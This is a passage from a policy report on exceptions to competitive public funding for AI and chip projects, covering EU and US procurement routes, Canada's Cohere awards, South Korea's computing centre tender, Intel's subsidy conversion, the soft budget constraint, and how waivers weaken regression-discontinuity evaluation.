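*Only one supplier can do the work*, either for technical reasons or because it holds exclusive rights. The public body must show that there is no reasonable alternative and that it did not create the monopoly by drafting its requirements too narrowly. If it asked for a model with exactly 500 billion parameters covering 24 languages, it would have to explain why 400 billion parameters or a different design would not do.

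The extreme urgency exception requires that an unforeseeable event make the normal deadlines impossible to meet and that the public body did not cause the delay. It is foreseeable that rivals will keep releasing better models, though a particular model might come as a surprise. An agency that had postponed its own tender twice would struggle to meet this test.

For grants, the exceptions include emergencies, organisations with a monopoly, and work that needs a particular body because of its technical competence or specialisation. EU legislation can also name a beneficiary directly. The official awarding the money must give reasons in the decision, but the public usually learns about a direct grant or contract only afterwards. A competitor can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. The competitor must show that the decision affects it directly and individually,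 which is easier for a rejected bidder than for a company that never had the chance to bid.

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for the 2028 to 2034 budget period, which would combine several existing programmes, including much of the EU's spending on digital technology. The proposal allows direct awards in justified cases. The case for direct awards is that the EU could react faster and support projects with only one serious candidate. The Commission can already make direct awards in some circumstances, so the new power matters most for projects that fail the existing tests. How much it weakens competition will depend on whether the final law defines a justified case or leaves the definition to the annual work programmes, which officials can change much more easily.

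If the Commission won't approve a subsidy under the State aid rules, a member state can instead ask the Council, where national governments meet, to allow it because of "exceptional circumstances". The Council must agree unanimously, so any member state with a competing developer can veto the subsidy. A second treaty exception protects essential security interests in the production of arms, but a general-purpose AI model would rarely qualify.

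### American routes

The US spends much of its public AI money through contracts, and federal agencies can avoid an open competition in several ways.

| Route | Who decides | What they must show | What becomes public | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole-source contract | A contracting official, with more senior approval for larger sums | One of seven legal grounds, such as a single capable supplier or urgency | A written justification, usually within 14 days after the award | Competitors, before the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or a federal court |
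| Other transaction agreement for a prototype | An agency with this power, such as the Defense Department | A prototype that serves the agency's mission, plus a condition such as cost sharing | Often only the award and its value | Competitors, but on narrower and less settled grounds |
| Funding under the Defense Production Act | The President or an official with delegated power | The item is essential to defence and industry will not supply it in time | A formal finding, with notice to Congress | Mainly Congress, through hearings and budgets |

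In a sole-source justification, the agency has to give its reason, describe how it looked for other suppliers, name any that expressed interest, and explain what it will do to allow competition next time. A contract based on urgency can normally last no longer than a year. If a competitor protests promptly to the GAO, the agency usually has to pause the contract, although it can override the pause for urgent reasons.

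One of the seven grounds, national security, applies when open competition would reveal what the agency needs. The agency must still seek offers from as many suppliers as it safely can. The public interest ground is much broader, but the head of the agency must invoke it personally and notify Congress 30 days before the award.

"Other transactions" are agreements exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Congress created them partly to attract companies that want to avoid those rules. The Defense Department can use one for a prototype only if a small or non-traditional contractor participates significantly, at least a third of the cost comes from non-federal sources, or a senior official finds exceptional circumstances. The cost-sharing option resembles South Korea's matching rules. However, a large AI developer with little previous defence work can often qualify as non-traditional, and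 then it does not have to pay anything.

The department used this route in June 2025 for an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of frontier AI. The money pays for government uses of AI, not for a share of a training run. If an agency chose a prototype's developer competitively and the prototype succeeds, the agency can award that developer the follow-on production contract, which may be much larger, without another competition. The GAO generally reviews only whether the agency was allowed to use this route, and federal courts have disagreed about how much more they can review.

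The Defense Production Act has the test most relevant to co-funding. To buy or subsidise production capacity, the President must find that the item is essential to national defence, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without government action, and that the funding is the most cost-effective and practical option. The second finding is a test of additionality, so a developer that could raise the money from investors should fail it, however important its model is. The President can waive parts of the test in a national emergency. Congress must periodically renew the main powers.

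### A worked waiver record

None of these routes produces a complete account of why one project deserved different treatment, but a ministry can write one in two pages. The example below uses Alder, the invented company from the first section. By the closing date of 1 March 2027, Alder had raised only €120 million of the €200 million it needed to match the state's money.

| Entry | What the ministry writes | What the entry prevents |
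|---|---|---|
| Criterion waived | The condition that private investors commit €200 million by 1 March. Alder has €120 million. All other criteria still apply. | One waiver growing into several |
| Reason | In small tests, Alder's design needed a third of the computing of the next-best bid. Investors want a larger test before they commit the other €80 million. | An appeal to "national importance" that would fit any bidder |
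| Evidence | A university laboratory repeated the small tests. Two investors have stated in writing how much they will pay and on what conditions. | Reliance on the company's own claims |
| Alternatives considered | Fund the second-ranked bid; pay only for the larger test; lower the match to €120 million for everyone and reopen the call for eight weeks. The ministry gives a reason for rejecting each. | Presenting the waiver as the only choice |
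| Substitute safeguard | The state pays €30 million, alongside €30 million of private money, for the larger test. It pays no more until investors commit the missing €80 million. | The state taking over the risk that investors refused |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2027. If the private money is still missing, the award ends. | A temporary exception becoming permanent |
| Publication date | 15 March, three weeks before the ministry signs the contract. | Competitors finding out too late to object |
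| Reviewer | The national audit office, which reports by 31 March 2028. | The officials who granted the waiver judging it themselves |

The safeguard limits how much the state can lose. If the ministry dropped the condition and paid the full €200 million, the public share would rise from 50% to 62.5%, and Alder would still be €80 million short of the project's cost. With the safeguard, the state risks €30 million before it knows whether the design works at a larger scale, and the public share stays at 50% throughout.

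Officials should write the alternatives entry before they decide, because it is the one most likely to change their minds. Reopening the call would be fairer to companies that stayed out because of the rule. If the training run will take a year, an eight-week delay is a weak reason to refuse them. The ministry might then change the rule and not need the waiver. Paying only for the larger test is also a serious option, since most of the waiver's benefit comes from that test.

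The reason and the evidence need to be specific enough to be disproved. The larger test can show whether "a third of the computing" is wrong, but nobody can disprove that Alder is strategically important. The ministry can remove technical details from the published version to protect Alder's design, as long as the audit office gets the full text. It should still publish the amounts, dates and criterion, because a rival needs these to see whether it could have asked for the same treatment.

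The expiry date works only if extending the exception is harder than letting it lapse. By December, the ministry will have spent money on Alder and praised it in public, and the investors may ask for another three months. For any extension, the ministry should therefore have to write a new record with new evidence and the test results. The audit office should receive that record too, and its head should not depend on the minister who signed the first record.

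## Direct awards and relaxed terms: three cases

Canada, South Korea and the United States have each departed from the usual process for a competition or contract, and in each case a single company or consortium benefited. Canada funded the AI developer Cohere before other firms had a realistic chance to apply. South Korea rewrote the terms for a national computing centre after two tenders drew no bids, and then received one bid. The US released the chipmaker Intel from most of the conditions on its subsidies and took shares in return.

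Canada in practice made a direct award, South Korea changed its rules, and the United States granted Intel a waiver. The Intel case concerns chip factories rather than model training. But Intel had to disclose more about its deal than an unlisted AI developer would, and a shareholder lawsuit has since revealed how Intel and the government reached it.

### Canada's award to Cohere

Cohere, based in Toronto, develops language models for businesses and governments. On 5 December 2024 Canada launched the AI Compute Challenge, offering up to C$700 million for data centres and promising an application process (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024). The next day Chrystia Freeland, then finance minister, promised Cohere up to C$240 million of that money (Department of Finance Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million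 for Cohere to scale-up AI compute*, 2024).

An open call therefore existed, but Cohere can't have gone through it in a day. The call, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *AI Compute Challenge*, accepts applications at any time and provides for checking each applicant's estimates before a decision. It lists the programme's aims without weights, so there is no published score on which to compare Cohere with later applicants. Cohere may have applied earlier to the Strategic Innovation Fund, an older programme under which the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists the award.

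The closest thing to an explanation came from an unnamed senior official quoted in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere's $725M Canadian AI compute plan* (Hemmadi, 2025). The official said that Cohere was the only Canadian AI company large enough on its own to persuade a cloud provider to build new infrastructure in the country. This first award took more than a third of the budget, but the official expected it to be a one-off in its size and structure and said that later awards would probably go to Canadian suppliers of computing instead of buyers.

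The money pays for up to a third of a C$725 million project, mainly to buy computing time. The supplier is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Strategic Response Fund* statement places CoreWeave's new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Cohere had been training its models in the US because it couldn't get enough computing in Canada, so the award probably affected where it trains them more than whether it does.

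Canadian data-centre operators complained that the programme was helping an American rival. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst said the company had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. If so, that process, run by a private company, was the only known competition in the arrangement.

Neither the December announcement nor the March 2025 announcement finalising the award (Government of Canada, 2025) named CoreWeave. The register gives the maximum sum and an end date of April 2049. It lists the contribution as "partially conditionally repayable", but doesn't give the amount Cohere must repay or the conditions. The announcements don't give the number of chips or hours, so outsiders can't work out what the public is paying for computing. The government expected the data centre to open in 2025.

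#### The second investment

On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion more in Cohere, this time in exchange for shares. The government negotiated the deal through a state-owned company, the Canada Development Investment Corporation (BetaKit, *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*). The investment is part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, which Cohere (2026) said would value the company at C$35.7 billion. If the government pays the same price as the other investors, it will own about 4.5% of Cohere.

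Ottawa has published more conditions this time. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* lists at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada, C$1.7 billion of spending on computing infrastructure by 2030, a Canadian headquarters and continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The payments will come in stages, but AI minister Evan Solomon declined to give the commercial terms of those stages, saying only that jobs and revenue targets were key (BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*). None of the published conditions concerns how good the models should be. Some may also require little extra spending from Cohere, since a company raising C$7 billion partly to pay for computing would have bought a lot of it anyway.

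### South Korea's National AI Computing Center

South Korea's science ministry wanted a centre that would provide AI chips to companies, universities and research institutes. A special purpose company would own it, with the state holding 51%. According to Bizhankook, the state and private investors were to contribute up to 200 billion won each.

The tender drew no bids in May 2025 and none when the ministry reopened it from 2 to 13 June. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* attributed this to heavy liability and doubts about profit. A buyback clause could have required the private shareholders to buy the state's shares, leaving companies with much of the commercial risk in a business that the state controlled.

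The ministry relaxed the disputed terms for all bidders and held a third tender from 8 September to 21 October:

| | First two tenders | Third tender |
|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 51% | Below 30% |
| Buyback clause | Yes | No |
| Korean-made AI chips | Required | More flexible |
| Bids | None | One |

Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, led the only bid. Naver Cloud, Kakao and the telecom company KT joined it, although each might plausibly have joined a rival consortium. The bid also decided where the centre would go. It proposed Haenam, in the southwest, so Gwangju, a city that had hoped to host the centre, held an emergency meeting, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Submits Sole Bid for National AI Computing Center*.

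Breeze in Flow's *The state is paying for AI* reports that, in the final split, public institutions paid 116 billion won for 29% and private participants paid 284 billion for 71%, of which Samsung SDS has 30%. The state lost its majority and, with less than a third of the votes, can't block major changes unless the shareholders' agreement gives it a veto. The consortium also includes the regional government, so the public share is higher than 29% if the region bought any of the "private" shares.

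Construction of the National AI Computing Center in Haenam began on 3 August 2026. The centre should have 15,000 accelerators (AI chips) by 2028 and cost 2.5 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Breaking ground for National AI Computing Center* (2026). Herald Business' *National AI computing center to break ground in Haenam on Monday* also reports a target of 50,000 accelerators by 2030.

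Neither number shows how much computing power the centre will have unless the type of chip is known. By the EU's index, 15,000 Vera Rubins would be equivalent to about 109,000 H100s. But at the price in South Korea's own frontier budget, they would cost 5.8 trillion won, more than twice the planned cost of the whole centre, so the operator will need less expensive chips or more money. Power is another limit. The site is to start with 40 megawatts and grow to 80, but 50,000 chips that draw as much power as AMD's MI455X would need 125.

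It was reasonable for the ministry to leave the type of chip open two years before purchase, but it could still have set a minimum in H100-equivalents, as EuroHPC JU did, and let the operator choose how to meet it. Because the target is only a number of chips, the operator could meet it with 15,000 low-performance ones.

The centre has no results yet. Its first service is due in 2027, using chips in an existing Samsung SDS data centre (안, 2026, *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화*).

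### The conversion of Intel's subsidies

Intel won up to $7.86 billion in November 2024 under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the US. It was also due $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the American military. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion of the first award.

That month, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over ties to China, and then met Tan at the White House. On 18 August David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, called Intel's finance chief about exchanging the subsidies for shares. Intel's notes of the call, reported from court documents in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), record a warning against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board considered the terms unattractive but approved the deal on 22 August.

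The shareholder who brought the lawsuit calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and obtained better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

Under the agreement described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay Intel the outstanding $5.7 billion at once and the $3.2 billion as the company met Secure Enclave's terms. In return, it would get 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says U.S. govt will take a 10 percent ownership stake* (2025). At that price, the government would receive stock worth about $10.7 billion for $8.9 billion it had already promised to pay.

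It also got a warrant, an option to buy about 5% more of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%.

A second filing, also Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), lists what happened to the conditions of the original award. Intel's press release adds the clawback:

| Condition | After August 2025 |
|---|---|
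| Intel receives money as projects reach milestones | Dropped |
| The state gets part of a project's cash flow above a threshold | Dropped |
| The state can claw back the $2.2 billion already paid | Dropped |
| Intel follows workforce policies beyond what the law requires | Dropped |
| No subsidies for dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| No change of control involving prohibited foreign entities | Kept |
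| Limits on expansion and joint research abroad | Kept |

Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and this replaced any further milestones. The US government gave up its contractual power to make Intel finish particular factories, and exchanged its share of those factories' profits for a stake in the whole company. The government must normally vote as the board recommends. It gets no board seat and no special right to information, so the usual argument that a public shareholder learns about problems early does not apply.

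The stake has been profitable on paper. It was worth $27.1 billion at the closing price on 1 December 2026, down from $61.7 billion at the end of June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Both figures include shares that the state receives only as it makes the Secure Enclave payments. The 274.6 million shares that Intel issued outright would account for $17.2 billion of the December value.

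A higher share price doesn't show that the subsidies achieved their purpose. Intel's planned factory in Ohio was still behind schedule in August 2026, when the company sold $20 billion of new shares partly to pay for it. An evaluator would need to know whether Intel is building more in the US than it would have under the old contract.

### Four reasons for discretion

Competition is pointless if only one company can do the work, and officials may know this before they publish a call. Among the three cases, only South Korea tested this claim, by inviting bids three times. Even generous terms attracted only one consortium, which partly supports the claim. But the same companies that seemed unable to build the centre in June were ready to do so in October, once they were offered an acceptable contract.

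In Canada, other companies had applied to the AI Compute Challenge by March 2025, some with plans to build and run data centres themselves. Nobody knows whether one of them, or a group of smaller AI developers placing a joint order, could have matched Cohere's project. The words "on its own" in the official's explanation do not rule that out.

Intel described itself as the only company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge logic chips in the US. That is a reason to choose Intel for a subsidy, but it doesn't justify dropping the milestones, because the government set them after choosing Intel.

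The Intel deal was fast. The signing came four days after Shapiro's call, and Intel had $5.7 billion five days later. But the deadline was Friday because the president expected to announce a deal that day, and it was unrelated to how long a factory takes to build.

Awarding the money directly saved Canada less time than it seemed to. Freeland announced the award a day after the programme opened, but the agreement did not begin until 10 March 2025. An eight-week call starting on 5 December would have closed at the end of January, leaving more than five weeks to assess the bids. The government had also known about the money since its 2024 budget and spent the summer consulting more than 1,000 interested parties.

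South Korea's experience suggests that competition is not the main cause of delay. After the only bid arrived, the ministry still had to evaluate it, get approval for the equity and agree with the consortium on the board and on each side's rights. Financial News (2026) reported in January that the schedule had slipped. More than nine months passed between the single bid and the ground-breaking, about twice as long as the gap between the first tender and the third.

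Some confidentiality is reasonable, because CoreWeave would not want its competitors to see what it charges Cohere, and a developer's training plans can be valuable to rivals. But Intel published the price, the number of shares, the warrant and the voting terms of its deal within days, because securities law requires listed companies to disclose important contracts. Nothing suggests that this harmed Intel, even though part of the deal concerned secret military work.

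Cohere has no such duty while it remains private, and the Canadian government did not impose one. If funders demanded the same disclosure from private AI developers, some might refuse the money, though a company that needs C$1.6 billion may not have many other funders that require less disclosure.

What was kept secret also differed between the two countries. The public knew what Intel had agreed to, but learned how the government had pressed for it only through the lawsuit.

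Unforeseen events are the best argument in principle for exceptions, because a ministry can't write criteria for a technology that does not exist yet. None of the three cases is a good example. Canada had planned its programme for months, and Intel's decline was visible well before it signed its contract in 2024. South Korea did not foresee that companies would reject its terms, but it could deal with that by changing them for everyone. The preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026 was more of a surprise, but the Korean ministry also responded to it with a new call, not a direct award.

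### Favouritism and bargaining power

A government that chooses a company without a competition will have trouble proving that it chose fairly. After the October announcement, the Conservative MP David Bexte accused the Canadian government of rewarding insiders. He pointed out that Dominic Barton, whom the government had appointed to chair the agency Invest in Canada, is a partner at Radical Ventures, Cohere's first investor (Juno News' *Carney’s $1.6B Cohere deal sparks Liberal insider controversy*).

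This is weak evidence. The appointment dates from July 2026, long after the first award, and the charge includes no evidence that Barton took part in either decision. Private investors, led by the German retail company Schwarz Group, are also paying for most of the new round. But the government cannot produce a ranking in which Cohere came first and has not published the terms, so it has little evidence to refute the charge.

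The evidence of favouritism is stronger in the Intel case, which is unusual because the favour came with a threat. Shapiro told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025) reported that Trump had hosted technology leaders whose companies could become Intel customers, and that some foreign chipmakers feared an unfair advantage. A Commerce Department official replied that the investment gave Intel a chance but no guarantee. It is unknown how many orders Intel has won because customers wanted to please the government.

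Another objection is that a company can demand more once it knows the government can't do without it. Freeland told Cohere's staff that she was "absolutely committed to create the conditions that keep you here at home", according to the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024). Such a remark is friendly but a poor way to open a negotiation, because the company then knows that any hint of leaving will get attention.

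The government then became more dependent on Cohere. In August 2025 it signed an agreement with the company on using its AI in public services, and that autumn the industry minister promised to make Cohere "a Canadian champion". By the 2026 round, losing the company would have embarrassed the government. In return for its support, the government did obtain shares and a promise that Cohere would keep its headquarters in Canada, but no one can tell which side did better without the commercial terms.

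South Korean companies strengthened their position by refusing to bid. The ministry gave up its majority stake, the buyback clause and a firm requirement to use Korean chips. In return, it had to contribute only 116 billion won, while its original plan allowed for up to 200 billion. Once Samsung SDS was the only bidder, its consortium knew that the ministry would have to hold a fourth tender if they failed to agree.

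The Intel case mostly shows the opposite. An allegedly indispensable company gave up almost a tenth of its stock because the government still held most of the promised money and could hurt it in other ways. Where a company depends on one government for subsidies, regulation and customers, discretion may strengthen that government's bargaining position. But in Intel's case, the government used its position to get shares and gave up the conditions that protected the subsidy's purpose.

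### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint to explain why socialist economies suffered from shortages. A company's budget constraint is soft if it can expect someone else, usually the state, to pay the costs it can't cover, and hard if it must close instead. *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) quotes Gérard Roland's explanation that loss-making state companies in these economies never shut down. Their managers therefore paid little attention to prices and kept asking for more materials, which led to general shortages.

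*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) notes that economists have since applied the concept to market economies. Maskin describes capitalist countries as less vulnerable but hardly immune, citing the Asian financial crisis. AI developers resemble Kornai's managers in at least one respect, since they can almost always use more chips.

The damage starts before any rescue takes place. Suppose Alder, the invented AI developer, can choose between a cautious plan that will earn €20 million and a bold plan with an equal chance of earning or losing €100 million. The bold plan earns nothing on average, so Alder should choose the cautious plan if it has to bear its own losses.

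Now suppose that losing its only AI developer would cost the country €100 million, and that the ministry could save Alder by covering €80 million of the loss. If the bold plan fails, the ministry will pay, because €80 million is less than €100 million. Alder can work this out in advance. Its expected profit from the bold plan is now

0.5 × €100 million − 0.5 × €20 million = €40 million,

which is twice what it would earn from the cautious plan. Taxpayers can expect to pay 0.5 × €80 million = €40 million. Alder and the taxpayers together gain nothing on average, and the country loses the €20 million that the cautious plan would have produced.

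This can happen even when the ministry is honest and careful. It would do better if it could credibly promise never to rescue Alder, but it can't, because a rescue will be the sensible choice once Alder needs one. Kornai and colleagues compare this with other commitment problems in economics. A direct award can make the problem worse, because it shows the company that the government regards it as irreplaceable and may leave the country without a second developer.

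South Korea's computing centre already shows some signs of a soft constraint. At the ground-breaking, the science ministry planned to consider helping the centre find customers and money in its early years, according to 조 and 민. Removing the buyback clause also left the state with more of the losses if the centre fails. But private shareholders would lose the 284 billion won they have at stake before they could count on any rescue.

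The second investment in Cohere was seven times as large as the first, but it was not a rescue, since the company had private investors and reported that its annual recurring revenue had grown by 165% in a year. The arrangement will be tested if Cohere misses a milestone and the government has to decide whether to withhold money from a company it partly owns.

For Intel, the government relaxed the contract by paying without further milestones, but the new shares issued in the deal substantially reduced existing shareholders' stakes. When Intel sold $20 billion of shares in August 2026, private investors supplied the money and the government put in nothing new, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*. That counts against the idea that Intel can simply rely on the state for funding, but the share price was high at the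 time. It is uncertain whether the government would stay out if Intel were close to failing.

### Why a rule for everyone can still favour one bidder

South Korea changed the terms for every possible bidder. The US changed one company's contract, and any other chipmaker with a CHIPS Act award stayed bound by its milestones unless it negotiated its own deal. The Korean approach is fairer, and it need not cost more in a competition with a single winner, because the ministry offers the better terms to everyone but grants them only to the winning consortium. A waiver saves the time of another tender, but the ministry never finds out what the relaxed terms would have been worth to a competitor.

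A general rule change can have the same effect as a waiver for one company. Suppose three companies stay out of a tender. Fir objects to a 51% public stake, Hazel needs four months to find a site, and Larch can't afford a buyback clause. If the ministry lowers the public stake, keeps the buyback clause, and reopens the tender for six weeks, all three face the same new rules, but only Fir can bid. The ministry may not have intended to favor Fir. It had to learn what was wrong with the tender by talking to companies, and it may have heard from Fir most often.

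South Korea avoided part of this problem by relaxing several disputed terms at once. But its third tender was open for just over six weeks, which suited companies that already had partners, a site and a financing plan. There is no evidence that the ministry wrote the new terms for Samsung SDS, and it is unknown whether another consortium came close to bidding.

The Korean ministry was right to hold a new tender, because cutting the public stake from 51% to 29% was far too big a change for a private negotiation, judged by the EU's rule on failed calls. It could have made that tender more open by asking all interested companies in writing what had kept them out and publishing their answers. A deadline of three or four months would also have helped newcomers, and the delay would have been modest compared with the nine months that followed.

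## How exceptions affect evaluation and audit

To measure what its money achieved, a funder has to estimate what would have happened without it. The best evidence usually comes from similar companies that applied and were rejected. Waivers shrink this comparison group by funding companies that would otherwise have been rejected, and direct awards leave no rejected applicants to compare. South Korea's computing centre received only one bid, so evaluators won't be able to compare the winner with a losing bidder.

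Auditors, who check whether officials followed the rules, depend more on records than on comparisons.

### Narrow winners and near misses

Suppose an agency scores several hundred proposals out of 100 and funds every one that scores at least 60, which is also the overall pass mark in the EU's gigafactory tender. If the funded companies are doing much better than the others five years later, that alone is weak evidence that the funding helped, because the agency picked them for their strong teams and plans, and they might have done better anyway.

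If the pass mark is 60, a proposal with 61 points is hardly better than one with 59, and a different assessor might have reversed the two. If companies just above the mark later do much better than those just below it, the funding is the most likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, after the jump in results at the pass mark. It needs a score, a cutoff and a treatment (here, the funding), according to Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik's *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019).

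The method also requires that nobody can adjust a chosen proposal's score to get it past the pass mark. If assessors know the mark and give a favourite 61 instead of 59, the two groups are no longer alike.

#### Howell's study of energy grants

Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, used this method to study small research grants that the US Department of Energy awarded through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme for American companies with fewer than 500 employees. Her report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), covers 5,021 ranked applications to 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013. On average, 11 companies entered each competition and fewer than two won.

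The department's procedure suited the method well because officials ranked the companies, with the help of outside experts' reviews, before a separate office decided how many would win. The officials did not know where the cutoff would be, so they could not place a favoured company just above it.

Winners of a first-stage grant, worth up to $150,000, did much better than companies that narrowly missed one:

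| Outcome | Effect of a first-stage grant |
|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | About 250% more |
| Chance of raising venture capital | 19% instead of 10% |
| Chance of earning revenue | 63% instead of 52% |
| Employees | 19% more |
| Payroll | 29% more |
| Revenue | 15% more |
| Average wage | 11% more |

The figures for venture capital and the chance of earning revenue come from an earlier version of the study, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). The published article, *Financing Innovation* (2017), also found that a grant roughly doubled the chance of raising venture capital. Howell could not link a company's patents to the research the grant paid for, so the table shows how the grants affected whole companies.

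A company's rank did not predict how well it did later. If rank predicts so little, a ministry loses little by funding the fifth-ranked company instead of the second, which weakens one objection to exceptions. But officials could not tell which companies would do best even with expert reviews, so there is also reason to doubt a minister who is certain that one project is exceptional.

First-stage winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. Each competition had too few applicants to compare narrow winners with near misses, so Howell compared all winners with all losers. This tends to overstate the grants' effect, since the winners were probably stronger to begin with. Even so, the second grant had no statistically significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. It doubled citation-weighted patents, but its effect per dollar was much smaller than the first grant's.

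Some of the best companies had also stopped applying. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell reports that almost 40% of first-stage winners did not apply for the second grant, and that these companies were disproportionately venture-backed. She attributes this to eligibility rules, which excluded companies that had changed their business strategy or were majority-owned by investors. When a criterion keeps out strong applicants, changing it for everyone helps more than offering a waiver, because companies that never apply can't receive one.

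Santoleri and colleagues used the same method on a European grant scheme for small companies and also found sizeable effects. They could separate the effect of the money from that of the prestige by looking at applicants that received only an official quality stamp, and these companies did not improve. If the same holds for larger firms, an official endorsement would help a developer like Domyn less than it might expect.

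None of these studies covers anything like a frontier training run. The American grants helped young companies and first-time winners most. At the prices used earlier, $150,000 would pay for about 50,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The results are most relevant to programmes with many small awards, such as Canada's computing fund.

### What waivers do to the comparison

Suppose 30% of companies near the pass mark would develop a working model without funding, and 40% would with it. The true effect of funding is then 10 percentage points. If the agency follows its rule strictly, 40% of companies just above the mark succeed and 30% of those just below it do, so an evaluator who compares the two groups finds the full effect.

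Now suppose officials grant waivers to 40% of the near misses. The chance of getting money now jumps by only 0.6 at the pass mark, from 0.4 to 1. The success rate below the mark rises to 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%, while the rate above it is still 40%. The evaluator sees a jump of 6 points:

observed jump = true effect × jump in funding = 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06.

An evaluator who knows about the waivers can divide 0.06 by 0.6 to recover the effect of 0.10. If the ministry kept no record of the waivers, the evaluator will report 0.06 and understate the programme's benefit by 40%.

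Even with good records, the estimate becomes less precise, because dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the random error. David McKenzie's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, published by the World Bank, explains that the sample needed is proportional to one divided by the square of the difference in funding rates. A difference of 0.6 therefore requires 1 ÷ 0.6², or about 2.8, times as many projects as a difference of 1 would.

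| Near misses funded anyway | Jump in funding | Observed jump if the true effect is 0.10 | Sample needed, compared with no waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.6 times |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 2.8 times |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 6.3 times |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 25 times |

Howell had data on 428 competitions over 19 years. If the department had funded 40% of the near misses, Howell would have needed about 1,190 competitions for equally precise results, which would have taken more than 50 years at the same rate. If it had funded all of them, no sample would have been large enough. As *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (2026) explains, a regression discontinuity design cannot identify the effect of receiving a treatment when the jump in the probability of treatment at the cutoff is zero, and the estimate is unstable when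 the jump is close to zero.

Portfolio rules, which let an agency pass over high-scoring bids, have a similar effect. If an agency funds 80% of bids just above the cutoff and 40% of those just below it, the chance of funding rises by only 40 percentage points at the cutoff.

#### When officials choose well

These figures assume that funding helps every company equally. But officials try to give waivers to the companies that will benefit most. Suppose they succeed, and the 40% with waivers gain 16 points while the other 60% would gain 6. The average is still 10. But the success rate below the mark is now 30% + 0.4 × 16% = 36.4%, so the observed jump is 3.6 points. Dividing by 0.6 gives 6 points, well below the true average of 10.

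Comparing companies just above and just below the pass mark measures the effect of funding only on companies whose funding depended on that mark. Companies granted a waiver would have received money on either side of it, so the estimate leaves out their results. Officials who choose well when granting waivers can therefore make their programme look worse. A ministry that wants to know whether its waivers worked needs separate evidence.

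Quietly raising a bid's mark damages an evaluation more than openly granting a waiver, because the favoured bid is counted among the narrow winners and the evaluator can't correct for the decision. An unusually large number of bids just above the pass mark can be a warning sign, and Cattaneo and colleagues' second volume (2023) includes checking for this among its standard tests. The gigafactory tender's experts know every pass mark in advance, but the tender will not have the many bids this check needs.

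### Projects without a score

Cohere's first award has no published score, so an evaluator can't identify the companies that nearly matched it. The best remaining option is to compare Cohere with other AI developers, but Cohere was the largest in Canada before the award, so any later difference could be due to its size.

South Korea's preliminary feasibility study produced scores, so in principle an evaluator could compare projects on either side of its pass mark. There would be few projects to compare, since only 20 to 30 studies are done a year, according to Bizhankook, and they range from roads to research programmes. Exempted projects have neither a score nor the study's forecast of costs and benefits, which an evaluator could have checked against the results.

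The government has not made good use of the forecasts it has. Ji Pyo Kim (김), who proposed a system for following up on projects after the study, found no systematic way of monitoring their progress and evaluating their outcomes. Unless officials return to the projects they studied, they cannot show that skipping the study made no difference. The seven research projects exempted in August 2025 are still too recent to show whether it did.

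### When there are only a few projects

The Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge had one winner, and the gigafactory tender will have at most seven. That is too few for regression discontinuity, and would be even if the rules were perfect and had no exceptions. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend at least about ten cases on each side of the cutoff for even the narrowest comparison. Funders of these programmes need other evidence, and have to arrange most of it before they pay.

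Evaluators can use milestones fixed beforehand to check whether a project delivered, but not whether it needed the money. As South Korea's 95% target showed, a milestone has to specify the test and its version. If officials later change the milestone, they should keep reporting the original result alongside the new one. Because the US government dropped Intel's remaining milestones, evaluators can see what Intel builds but have no contractual timetable to measure it against.

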